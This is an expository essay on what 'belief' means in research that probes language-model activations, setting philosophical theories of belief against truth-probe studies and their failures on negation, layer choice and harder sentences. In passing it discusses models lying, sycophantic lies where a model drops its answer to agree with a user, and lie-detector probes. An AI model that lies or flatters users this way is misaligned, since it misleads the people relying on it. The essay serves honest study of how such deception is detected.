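# What Counts as Belief in Studies That Probe Language Models

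## What are the main accounts of belief, and what does a probe measure?

Philosophers of mind use "belief" to mean the attitude people have toward whatever they take to be true. Most beliefs are mundane. People believe that they have heads and that the mug is on the desk, and they still believe these things while thinking about something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) follows the usual practice of classing belief as a propositional attitude, which is a stance, like hope or doubt, toward a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, so an English speaker and a German speaker can share the belief.

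Language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers often write that a model believes or knows something, and sometimes that it knows one thing and says another. Elicitation is any procedure for getting a model to reveal what it takes to be true. Some researchers train small classifiers on the numbers inside the model, some ask it questions, and some watch what it chooses. The word "belief" matters most in research on honesty. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes otherwise, so a test for lying needs a measure of belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of MASK, a test of lying explicitly based on the premise that models have beliefs researchers can elicit.

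Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, even in people, and this disagreement carries over to work on language models. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, write that the study of belief in models lacks a unified theoretical foundation. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace many disputes to researchers' unstated assumptions, which determine what evidence they consider relevant and how they interpret it. Two groups can therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the model believes anything.

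### From a sentence to a list of numbers

A language model first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The sentence "Paris is in France." might become five tokens, one for each of the four words and one for the full stop. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then revises these vectors in a series of steps called layers.

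In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for "France" can include information from "Paris", "is" and "in". A small neural network then transforms each vector separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called its activation. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to assign a probability to every possible next token. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a good model given "New Orleans is in" assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "aardvark".

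In models of this kind, information flows only forward through the text, so the activation for "Paris" contains no information from the later word "France", while the activation for the full stop can contain information about the whole sentence. Researchers studying how a model handles a claim therefore often read the activation of the claim's last token.

Training adjusts a language model's parameters over a vast body of text so that the token that comes next becomes more probable. Further training then shapes the model toward answers that people rate highly. Herrmann and Levinstein reject some critics' inference that a model cannot know anything because it only predicts sequences. They distinguish a training objective from the means by which a system meets it. Natural selection favoured reproductive fitness, for example, and humans came to track the truth anyway, at least in some domains.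 Millière and Buckner call the critics' mistake the redescription fallacy. Avoiding the fallacy doesn't show that models have beliefs, since a model might or might not track truth as a means to predicting text.

### What a linear probe computes

A probe is a separate model that takes an activation as input and predicts some property of the text. It never receives the text itself. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to scanning the brain of someone who is considering a claim and inferring from the scan alone whether the person believes it.

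A linear probe is a simple classifier of this kind. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Write *h* for the activation, *w* for the weights and *b* for the constant:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the activation at the end of "Paris is in France." is (2, 1), the weights are 1.5 and −1, and the constant is −0.5. Then z = 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and p is about 0.82. Suppose "Paris is in Spain." produces (0.5, 1.5). Then z = 0.75 − 1.5 − 0.5 = −1.25, and p is about 0.22. With a cut-off at 0.5, the probe classifies the first sentence as true and the second as false.

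To fit a probe's weights in the simplest design, a researcher collects many sentences, labels each one 1 for true or 0 for false, and records the language model's activations for each. A fitting procedure then looks for the weights that minimize the average penalty. If p is the probe's estimated probability that a sentence is true, the penalty is −log p for a sentence labeled 1 and −log(1 − p) for a sentence labeled 0. The language model's own parameters stay fixed. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. If the activations for true and false sentences separate along that direction, it is a truth direction.

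High accuracy on sentences outside the training set is good evidence that the activations carry information about the labels that a weighted sum can recover. Because the researcher fitted the weights to labels, the 0.82 estimates how likely it is that a sentence with this activation has the label "true". Interpreting it as the model's credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1, requires a further argument. The true sentences in the training set may also share some other property, and the probe may have picked up on that instead.

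A model may also contain information that it doesn't use. Millière and Buckner call decoding on its own "merely correlational", and give an example from grammar. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a model should continue with "are" and not "is". A probe may recover from the activations that the subject is plural, but this doesn't show whether that information affects the verb. When researchers erased the information about whether the subject was singular or plural, subject–verb agreement got worse, which is strong evidence that the model had been relying on it. Whether information must affect what the model does in this way to count as a belief depends on what a belief is.

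### Representationalism

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an internal representation with that content that plays the role of a belief. Eric Schwitzgebel, who rejects the view, grants in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022) that it is probably the dominant one. Jerry Fodor is its best-known defender, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Eric Mandelbaum and Jake Quilty-Dunn among the more recent ones. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes a passage in which Fodor sets out three conditions a psychological theory must meet to posit beliefs and desires. It must posit states whose content can be evaluated (a belief can be true or false), those states must have causal powers, and the generalisations of everyday psychology, such as that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want, must be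 largely true of them.

Fodor took the representations to be sentences in an inner "language of thought", because he thought that thought has the combinatorial structure of language. Anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi, as one would expect if thoughts have parts that a thinker can rearrange. Representationalists also draw on experiments. People are faster and make fewer errors when they have to sort the spades and clubs out of a deck of cards than when they have to sort out the non-diamonds and non-hearts, even though the cards are the same. If a belief about the task is a structured representation, the difference makes sense, because the second representation contains negations, which take work to process. It is harder to see how a bare disposition to pick out the black cards would explain it.

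Some representationalists think beliefs are more like inner maps than inner sentences. Fred Dretske started from simpler systems, such as marine bacteria whose internal magnets line up with the Earth's field and so guide them away from oxygen-rich water. On his account, the magnets represent a direction, but the bacteria have no beliefs, because belief requires an integrated set of such representations, partly acquired through learning and ready to guide behaviour. He regarded disputes over how rich this set must be as terminological.

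On this account, a model believes that Paris is in France if some state inside it has that content and the model uses the state as believers use beliefs, to draw inferences and work out what to do. If there is no such state, the model does not have the belief, however well it answers questions about Paris. It also lacks the belief if the state exists but is not used, or if the state serves some other purpose, such as recording what a character in a story would say.

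Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some AI systems meet Fodor's conditions easily. Their main example is a group of language agents that Park and colleagues built to live in a simulated town called Smallville. A program writes each agent's observations into a memory file as English sentences and feeds the important ones to a language model, which produces the agent's plans. Those sentences can be true or false, and they affect what the agent does. But they are in a text file that anyone can open. A probe would look in the underlying model's activations, and the example doesn't show that the model has such states there.

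### Functionalism

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of its causal role between inputs, other states and behaviour, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a belief to a hard drive, which can be plastic or steel and use magnetic tape or lasers, as long as it stands in the right causal relations to a computer. Frank Ramsey had a version of this idea in the 1920s. He thought the degree of a belief was a causal property of it, roughly the extent to which we are prepared to act on it.

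David Lewis gave functionalism its standard method. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), he argues that a mental state can be defined as whatever occupies a certain causal role that links it to sensory stimuli, motor responses and other mental states. He compares this to a detective telling the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z committed a murder, and describing what each of them did. X, Y and Z are defined as whoever did those things. Lewis thinks everyday psychology defines mental states in the same way. His method is to collect the platitudes about belief, desire and action, replace each mental term with a variable, and ask which states of the creature make the result true.

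For the belief that Paris is in France, the platitudes are roughly these. Reading a reliable atlas tends to produce the belief. Combined with the belief that France is in Europe, it tends to produce the belief that Paris is in Europe. Combined with a wish to visit France, it can lead to an intention to go to Paris. Someone who has the belief will normally say so if asked, unless they have a reason to hide it. A model believes that Paris is in France if it has a state with causes and effects like these. If the model completes "Paris is in" with "France" only because the words so often occur together, and that association affects nothing else it does, then no state fills this role and the model does not have the belief.

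Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that we can't use functionalism to decide whether language agents have beliefs until someone specifies which role defines belief. Lewis drew the role from common-sense platitudes about belief. Psychofunctionalists draw it from experimental psychology, which has found regularities that common sense would not predict. In one well-known experiment, people did a boring task and were then paid to tell others it was fun. Those paid one dollar later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid twenty, apparently because a dollar was too little to justify the lie, so they changed their opinion of the task instead. If a state must behave this way to count as a belief, a model could satisfy all of Lewis's platitudes and still have no beliefs. Critics of psychofunctionalism regard this as chauvinism toward minds that work differently from ours.

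### Dispositionalism

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, reason and react in the ways typical of someone who believes it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote two definitions of this kind, neither of which refers to anything stored inside the believer. Under Robert Stalnaker's, a person believes P if they are inclined to act in ways that would generally get them what they want if P and the rest of their beliefs were true. Under Ruth Barcan Marcus's, which is similar, a believer is disposed to act as if the believed state of affairs obtains, given its desires, needs and circumstances.

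A case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the view's appeal. An alien called Rudolfo arrives by spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. Nobody knows what is in his head, but it still seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points. A dispositionalist would say he believes this whatever is in his head, as long as he has the right dispositions.

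On a dispositional account, a model believes that Paris is in France if it would say so when asked, plan a journey accordingly, and object to a text that puts the city in Spain. The model lacks the belief if this pattern breaks down, for instance if it answers correctly in a quiz but then books trips as though Paris were in Spain. This is true even if the model has a hidden representation with the right content.

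Roderick Chisholm raised one of the two standard objections to dispositional accounts, which is that no belief produces a particular behaviour by itself. Someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella only if they also believe that umbrellas keep off water and don't want to get wet, so a list of dispositions has to mention other beliefs and desires. This makes the account hard to apply to a model, because it is unclear what a model wants. Herrmann and Levinstein note that one can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by offering them a dollar if the event they choose happens, but that the same bet reveals little about a model, which can't receive the dollar and may not care about money. Their doubt is weaker for language agents, which can have goals and act on them. One agent in Smallville had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and it went round the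 whole town inviting residents and asking what they would like to do there.

The other objection is that people's behaviour doesn't always reflect their beliefs. A Muscovite in 1937 may believe that Stalin's purges are wrong and never show it. Schwitzgebel answers by including private dispositions, such as drawing a conclusion silently or feeling surprise. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call this wide dispositionalism, and they call versions that leave out conscious feelings narrow. On Schwitzgebel's wide version, a system with no conscious experience could be at most a borderline believer. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that Schwitzgebel's improvements don't save the account.

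### Interpretationism

Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs the best rationalising interpretation of its behaviour ascribes to it. According to Daniel Dennett, we can predict what a thing will do from physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which he called taking the intentional stance. Any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini). Dennett accepted that a good enough chess computer would therefore have beliefs. He excluded thermometers from having beliefs by requiring that ascribing beliefs to a system explain more than physics or engineering does.

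Donald Davidson started from the problem of translating a wholly unknown language. What a speaker means depends on what they believe, and the evidence for what they believe is largely what they say, so an interpreter has to work out both at once. The interpreter can do this only by constraining which beliefs to attribute to the speaker. Davidson used the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter should start by assuming a subject's beliefs are mostly true or reasonable.

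Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, refined the principle of charity. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out what Karl believes, wants and means. A crude version of charity would have us credit Karl with our own opinions wherever we can. Lewis thought it more charitable to allow for Karl's history of evidence and training, and to ascribe to him even the errors we would have made in his place. If nearly all the text a language model has learned from repeats a popular myth, Lewis's version favours crediting the model with belief in the myth, while the crude version favours crediting it with the truth. Lewis also held that the beliefs and desires we ascribe should give Karl good reasons for what he does, and that his beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has a special reason for deception or secrecy.

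On this account, a model believes Paris is in France if the interpretation that makes best sense of everything it does includes that belief, and doesn't believe it if the best interpretation leaves it out. But two incompatible interpretations might be equally good, and Dennett and Davidson both accepted that there may then be no fact about which is correct. Lewis conceded some indeterminacy where no interpretation fits all the constraints. But given proof that two different interpretations fitted perfectly, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints.

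### Where the accounts overlap

The four accounts overlap, and functionalism in particular is general enough to include versions of the other three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides the causal relations in a belief's role into backward-looking ones (what causes the belief) and forward-looking ones (what the belief causes). Someone who defines belief by the forward-looking relations alone is more or less a dispositionalist. A functionalist who holds that the state filling the role must be a representation is also a representationalist, as Fodor was. Interpretationists can be functionalists too, if they treat the functional states as posits of the interpretation.

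Lewis belongs to at least two camps, since his 1972 paper is a founding text of functionalism and *Radical Interpretation* is a classic of interpretationism. He did not change his mind between the two, and both rely on the same body of common sense. The 1972 paper uses it to define the causal roles, while *Radical Interpretation* uses it to constrain how Karl is interpreted. Something counts as a person's system of beliefs, desires and meanings if and only if it more or less conforms to those common-sense principles. Schwarz (2015) also traces Lewis's position to the dispositionalism of Gilbert Ryle, who analysed psychological words in terms of complex sets of behavioural dispositions.

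Schwarz also discusses a choice inside functionalism that bears on probes. A role functionalist identifies a belief with the property of having some state or other that plays the role. A realizer functionalist, as Lewis was, identifies it with the particular state that does the playing. Suppose a pattern of activation in some model plays the belief role for "Paris is in France". For the realizer functionalist that pattern is the belief, and a probe that detects it has detected the belief itself. For the role functionalist the probe has detected what implements the belief. (Schwarz thinks Lewis chose wrongly.)

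Although these accounts overlap, they still disagree about some cases. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up each remark in a gigantic table of every possible exchange. It has all the conversational dispositions of an intelligent speaker. A representationalist will say it has no beliefs, because it has no representation of Paris, for example, that it can reuse across conversations and combine with other representations. A functionalist who requires beliefs to interact with one another will agree. A dispositionalist who counts only what the machine would say in conversation must either accept that it has beliefs or add a condition about how the behaviour is produced. Millière and Buckner note that real language models are not lookup tables, since they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. The choice is therefore less sharp for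 actual models.

### What belief is and what indicates it

Each account is a constitutive claim, a claim about what belief is. Most research on models supports evidential claims, which are only about what indicates belief. The two are easy to confuse. Nearly everyone agrees that acting as if Paris were in France is good evidence of believing that it is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's framing, dispositionalists and their opponents disagree about whether being disposed to act that way is "tantamount to" the belief or merely an outward sign of it. Lewis's question about Karl's beliefs is constitutive. He writes that he is asking "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could find out what Karl believes.

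What belief is and what counts as evidence for it are separate questions, so researchers can use a method without committing to a theory. A dispositionalist can use a probe. If activations along a truth direction reliably predict how a model will answer, plan and object in untested situations, they are evidence about its dispositions, which on this view are what belief consists in. A representationalist can rely entirely on questions and answers, treating the answers as evidence of an inner state. Herrmann and Levinstein say that their own reasons for looking inside models are evidential. Behavioural evidence about models is thin and access to their internals is complete, which is the reverse of the situation with people. They also say that on many accounts of belief an internal representation of truth is not necessary.

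Interpretationism has two versions, a distinction Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take from William Child. Constitutive interpretationism holds that having beliefs consists in being interpretable as a believer. Non-constitutive interpretationism holds only that the two always go together, which leaves open what belief consists in. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* makes a weaker claim still. The paper tests whether ascribing beliefs to models helps predict their behaviour and reports that it does for highly capable models. It grants that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

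A researcher could also use an operational definition, which defines a term by how it is measured. For example, they might stipulate that a model "believes" whatever a given probe classifies as true. This definition is clear and legitimate, but it implies that the probe can't be wrong about the model's beliefs, which few people who build probes would want to claim.

### Finding the standard a study relies on

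Few papers state a theory of belief, and the method doesn't reveal one, so readers have to infer a paper's standard for belief from what the researchers do. Three questions are usually enough to identify it.

1. *What serves as the answer key?* Every measure of belief needs something to count as getting it right. The key might be the facts, the model's own answers, the laws of logic, or the model's later choices. Suppose a model has learned from its training text that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If the key is the facts, a probe scores a point for classifying the sentence as false, which is the wrong reading of what this model believes.
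2. *What result would make the authors withdraw the word "believes"?* If a failed intervention on the activations would do it, they require the model to use the representation. If inconsistent behaviour would do it, the standard is closer to a dispositional or an interpretationist one. If no result would, the word is working as an operational definition.
3. *Which measure do they trust when two conflict?* Suppose the probe's output for "Paris is in France" is high and the model says that Paris is in Spain. Authors who conclude that the model is lying have given the internal state the last word. Authors who conclude that the probe is faulty have given it to behaviour.

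*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* requires that the beliefs ascribed to a model predict what the model does. It would not apply the word "belief" to a model that behaved incoherently, and it found that early models are "not necessarily productively viewed as having beliefs". When a model's stated belief conflicts with its action, the natural reading is that neither reveals the real belief, and the mismatch counts against describing the model as having beliefs at all.

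Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for a belief-like representation (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use) and allow that models may have nothing that meets them. If so, they write, it would probably not be very useful to describe models as having beliefs. This makes the evidence from inside the model close to decisive, yet they also hold that belief in general may not require an internal representation. The two positions are consistent as long as a model's behaviour adds little evidence about whether it has beliefs, which becomes harder to maintain as models do more. If a model acted coherently in everything it did but no probe found a representation of truth, Herrmann and Levinstein would have to choose between the two positions.

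## What does a probe trained on true and false sentences treat as belief?

The simplest way to fit a truth probe is to use sentences that a researcher has labeled true or false. This is supervised learning, because a person supplies the correct answers. The researcher then tests the probe by measuring how often it correctly classifies sentences that were not used to fit it.

### Azaria and Mitchell's experiment

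Azaria and Mitchell (2023) ran an early and much-discussed version of this experiment in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They expected to find information about truth inside a model because it would help the model predict text. For example, a text is likely to call "The sun orbits the Earth" an old misconception in the next sentence, but more likely to move on to the other planets after "The Earth orbits the sun".

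A model could contain this information and still write false sentences, since it writes one token at a time and cannot revise earlier tokens. "Pluto is the smallest" is a plausible start to a sentence, but few endings would make it true. When Azaria and Mitchell gave GPT-4 those words, it completed the sentence with a false claim.

The researchers assembled 6,084 sentences on six topics, about half of them true. They built the sentences for five topics from tables. For example, the row for hydrogen gives its atomic number as 1, which makes a true sentence, and swapping in the number from another row makes a false one ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). For the sixth topic, scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and their opposites, then dropped 48 that at least one of two human checkers had questioned.

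They ran the sentences through two models from Meta, OPT-6.7b and LLaMA2-7b, each with 32 layers. Nobody knew which layer would have the most information about truth, so they tried five, from the middle layer to the last. Their classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it could use patterns in the activations that a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum, would miss.

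Each time, they trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth. A classifier that had merely learned which cities go with which countries would be no help with chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell thought this design forced the classifier to extract the model's "internal belief". These are the accuracies at the layer that did best for each model:

| Topic left out of training | OPT-6.7b, layer 20 | LLaMA2-7b, layer 16 |
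|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81% | 92% |
| Inventions | 73% | 89% |
| Chemical elements | 62% | 69% |
| Animals | 61% | 78% |
| Companies | 81% | 87% |
| Scientific facts | 68% | 83% |
| Average | 71% | 83% |

Guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The same classifier reached only 54% when it used activations from BERT, an older language model, so the wording alone isn't enough to tell true sentences from false ones. Showing OPT a few labeled examples and asking it directly also gave 54%.

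The method did worse on 245 sentences written by OPT. Accuracy was 64% at the best layer, and the classifier labelled about 70% of the sentences true, while human judges rated only 49% true. Azaria and Mitchell suspected that it was classifying any plausible sentence as true. Accuracy rose to 71% when they raised the cut-off for labelling a sentence true.

### Labels that come from the world

Azaria and Mitchell usually put "believes" in quotation marks and don't define it, but their procedure implies that a belief is an internal state that carries information about truth. By this standard, if a model's activations contain the information that separates true sentences from false ones, the classifier's output for a sentence shows whether the model believes it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) relies on the same standard when it describes a probe trained on labeled statements as able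 to detect whether the model believes a new one.

The labels, however, are based on facts about the world, not on what the model believes. Take again the model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. That sentence is false, so its label is 0. A probe that correctly detected the model's belief might output 0.9, for a penalty of 2.3. A probe that output 0.1 would get a penalty of 0.1. Both the fitting procedure and the accuracy test therefore favor the probe that is wrong about the model's belief.

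Azaria and Mitchell conjectured that their probe did badly on chemical elements because the models had read less about elements than about cities. If so, the 62% score reflects the model's ignorance as well as the probe's quality, and the design can't separate the two.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, trained a linear probe on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and measured the model's knowledge separately by checking whether it could complete a sentence with the right fact. The probe's AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen true sentence a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe reached an AUC of 0.989 on common facts that the model could complete, and 0.854 on a harder collection, where the model could complete only 32% of a sample. This fits Azaria and Mitchell's conjecture. It also suggests that models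 carry some information about facts they can't produce on request, although the completion test was strict and probably missed some of what the model knew.

Labeling sentences as true or false according to the facts amounts to the crude version of the principle of charity, since the researcher starts by assuming that the model shares the researcher's own opinions. Herrmann and Levinstein defend this as a starting point. They considered using reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, which would be closer to Lewis's version, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading much of the internet. True beliefs also better explain why a model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that researchers begin with easy questions, just as an interpreter of an unknown language starts with sentences about rain rather than monetary policy, and look for false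 beliefs once the method works.

I think this is sensible as a research plan, but the model's beliefs match the truth on the easy questions, so a probe that succeeds on them could have learned to detect either one.

Some researchers avoid the problem by selecting their questions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), for example, discards questions the model gets wrong, which removes false beliefs from the test. Others replace the correct answers with the model's own. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) fitted one version of their probe to the model's verdicts. Such a probe can detect mistaken beliefs, but it also changes the definition of belief to whatever underlies the model's ordinary answers.

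Labeling every sentence true or false also leaves out cases where a model has no belief either way. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) wrote sentences about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which no model can have learned about. Across 16 models, probes with only two classes often confidently classified these sentences as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe, which has a third class, "neither", did better. They also criticize earlier work for treating human labels as a guide to what the model knows. But their probe still learns "true" and "false" from facts about the world, so it has the same difficulty with a model's misconceptions.

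### Adding "not"

Before proposing their four standards for belief, Levinstein and Herrmann tested Azaria and Mitchell's method in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They rebuilt the probes on a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and got similar results, with 81–83% accuracy on scientific facts depending on the layer. The sentences contained hardly any negations, so they wrote negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and ran the probes on those.

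Probes trained only on the original, mostly affirmative sentences were 37–41% accurate on the negated facts, worse than guessing. Levinstein and Herrmann then made the test much easier by training new probes on all the original sentences, including the affirmative versions of the tested facts, plus 550 negated sentences about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%. Herrmann and Levinstein later summarized the result as a fall from over 80% to 40–60%.

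If the probes' outputs were the model's beliefs, the model would often believe both that the Earth orbits the sun and that it doesn't. The model writes fluent text full of negations, so it is probably not that confused. More likely, as Levinstein and Herrmann interpret it, the probes had learned to detect something else that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but not in sentences containing "not".

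### Properties that coincide with truth

Negated sentences are easy to add to a dataset. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the general problem, that a probe may learn something that only coincides with truth in its training data, is much harder to fix. They compare it to training a classifier to distinguish cows from camels. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, the classifier may learn to recognize grass and sand, and would then label a cow on a beach as a camel.

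Truth is especially easy to confuse with other properties because researchers can only use sentences they can label with confidence. This rules out "France is hexagonal", which is too vague, and "If the minimum wage is raised to $15 an hour, unemployment will increase", which economists dispute. The remaining sentences are settled facts and obvious falsehoods. The true ones are also the ones that most people accept, that scientists accept, and that anyone can easily verify online. A probe that detected any of these properties would score about as well as one that detected truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

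Mistakes in the labels can also favor a probe that detects what is widely accepted over one that detects truth. One sentence in Azaria and Mitchell's data states that humans have five senses. Most people would agree, but it isn't clearly true, since many ways of counting the senses give more than five. If the data contain enough sentences like this with the label "true", the probe that detects wide acceptance will get the higher score.

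Passing the negation test also doesn't rule out that a probe tracks wide acceptance. Most people accept "The Earth is not flat" and reject "The Earth is flat", so a probe that tracks wide acceptance would handle "not" correctly.

### Two directions

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why the probes had failed on negations. They found that affirmative sentences separate into true and false along one direction in activation space, and negated sentences along another. Both directions lie in the same plane, which they described using a general truth direction, which works for both kinds of sentence, and a polarity-sensitive direction, which flips when a sentence contains "not".

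In their model, a sentence's activation is roughly

a = m + τ·t_G + τπ·t_P

where m is an average activation, t_G is the general direction and t_P the polarity-sensitive one. The number τ is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and π is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one.

As a numerical example of the flip, suppose activations have only two dimensions, m is zero, t_G = (1, 0), and t_P = (0, 2). "Paris is in France" is true and affirmative, so its activation is (1, 0) + (0, 2) = (1, 2). "Paris is not in Spain" is true and negated, so its activation is (1, 0) − (0, 2) = (1, −2).

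Now suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on affirmative sentences only. In those sentences both numbers go with truth, and the second separates true from false more widely, so the probe might end up with a weight of 0.5 on the first number and 1 on the second. Compare it with a probe that uses only the general direction, with weights of 2 and 0:

| Sentence | Activation | Output of affirmative-only probe | Output of general probe |
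|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. (true) | (1, 2) | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Paris is in Spain. (false) | (−1, −2) | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Paris is not in Spain. (true) | (1, −2) | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| Paris is not in France. (false) | (−1, 2) | 0.82 | 0.12 |

For "Paris is not in Spain", the affirmative-only probe computes 0.5 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = −1.5, which the logistic function turns into 0.18. It gets both affirmative sentences right and both negated ones wrong. The general probe gets all four right.

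In this example, the second number is positive for both sentences that mention France and negative for both that mention Spain. It indicates whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of what else the sentence says. A model needs this information to judge either sentence, so the affirmative-only probe has found something real. But the probe's user has mistaken this information about Paris and France for information about whether the sentence is true.

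Vicidomini measured this kind of flip in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative sentences had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative sentences but 0.079 on negated ones, meaning that it scored the false sentence above the true one in about 92% of negated true-false pairs. The general direction had an AUC of 0.954 on the negated sentences.

Bürger and colleagues turned the finding into a classifier. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure. The researcher labels each training sentence as true or false and as affirmative or negated, then uses both labels to estimate the general direction. A separate logistic regression finds a second direction, which distinguishes affirmative from negated sentences. The final classifier uses only an activation's position along these two directions. According to a summary of *Truth is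 Universal*, it classified simple statements with 94% accuracy. In scenarios where the model itself produced lies, its accuracy was 95%, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression.

This is a large improvement, and the result on lies matters because the training sentences were so simple. But it doesn't show that the general direction represents only truth. In an online discussion of *Truth is Universal*, the paper's defence of the general direction included a concession that it might be a combination of other features, since nobody can test it on every kind of text.

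### Which layer, and which sentences

Bürger and colleagues had looked at a single layer of each model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At each layer they measured how much of the difference between true and false sentences each direction accounted for. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, the one Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third. In later layers, the general direction accounted for more than the polarity-sensitive one.

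So the two-dimensional plane may be a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed feature of how models represent truth. Poulis and colleagues interpret the early layers as capturing surface features of the sentence. In the example above, I think the model may first retrieve whether Paris and France belong together and only later take account of the "not".

The choice of layer greatly affects which beliefs we would attribute to a model from a probe's output. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative sentences about cities. From layer 4 onward, the probes classified other affirmative sentences almost perfectly, but from layers 4 to 10 they misclassified nearly all negated sentences. Someone who took the output at layer 7 as the model's beliefs would conclude that it believes Paris is not in France, but a middle layer would lead to the opposite conclusion. The middle layer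 is the sensible choice, partly because it gives answers we consider correct and consistent, so this choice also relies on charity.

Poulis and colleagues also tested how well probes generalize to harder sentences. Probes trained on simple facts about cities worked on negations and on two facts joined by "and", but failed on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Training on a similar task with two cities didn't help much, giving an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. The activations therefore contain information about whether the count is right, but training on the simpler sentences doesn't find a direction that captures it.

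The pattern was similar for arithmetic, where probes did well on sentences with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, and much worse on those with two or three. This failure is harder to interpret because Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could do the calculations. If a model can't work out (37 + 15)/(12 − 8), it may have no belief about the answer for a probe to find. The harder sentences were also longer, which may have affected the probes.

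A probe's results also depend on the instructions in the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the direction that best separated true from false was almost at right angles to the one they had found without the question. Jang and colleagues found a similar effect. Their probe had an AUC of 0.815 when the prompt asked whether a proposed answer was correct, but 0.650 when it asked whether the answer was incorrect. They then compared activations for the same answer under different instructions and removed the directions that changed with the instruction from the probe. This raised the AUC on the negated question to 0.802.

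A probe can fail on new material even if the model has a general representation of truth. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on five kinds of truth, such as empirical truths and truths within fiction, and found that a probe for one kind usually worked on the others. The same probes were close to chance on sycophantic lies, where a model abandons its original answer to agree with the user. But a probe trained on all the kinds of sentence together, including the sycophantic lies, worked on all of them. So the model had a direction in its activations common to every kind, which the probes trained on narrower sets had missed.

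This supports the view that models have a general representation of truth, but it also raises a problem for the method. If a probe finds the common direction only after training on every kind of case, researchers can't be sure it will work on a kind they haven't thought of. That matters because they built the probe to use on sentences whose truth they don't know.

### From decoding to belief

Suppose a probe handles negation, works at a well-chosen layer and succeeds on every topic its builders try. Does it detect what the model believes?

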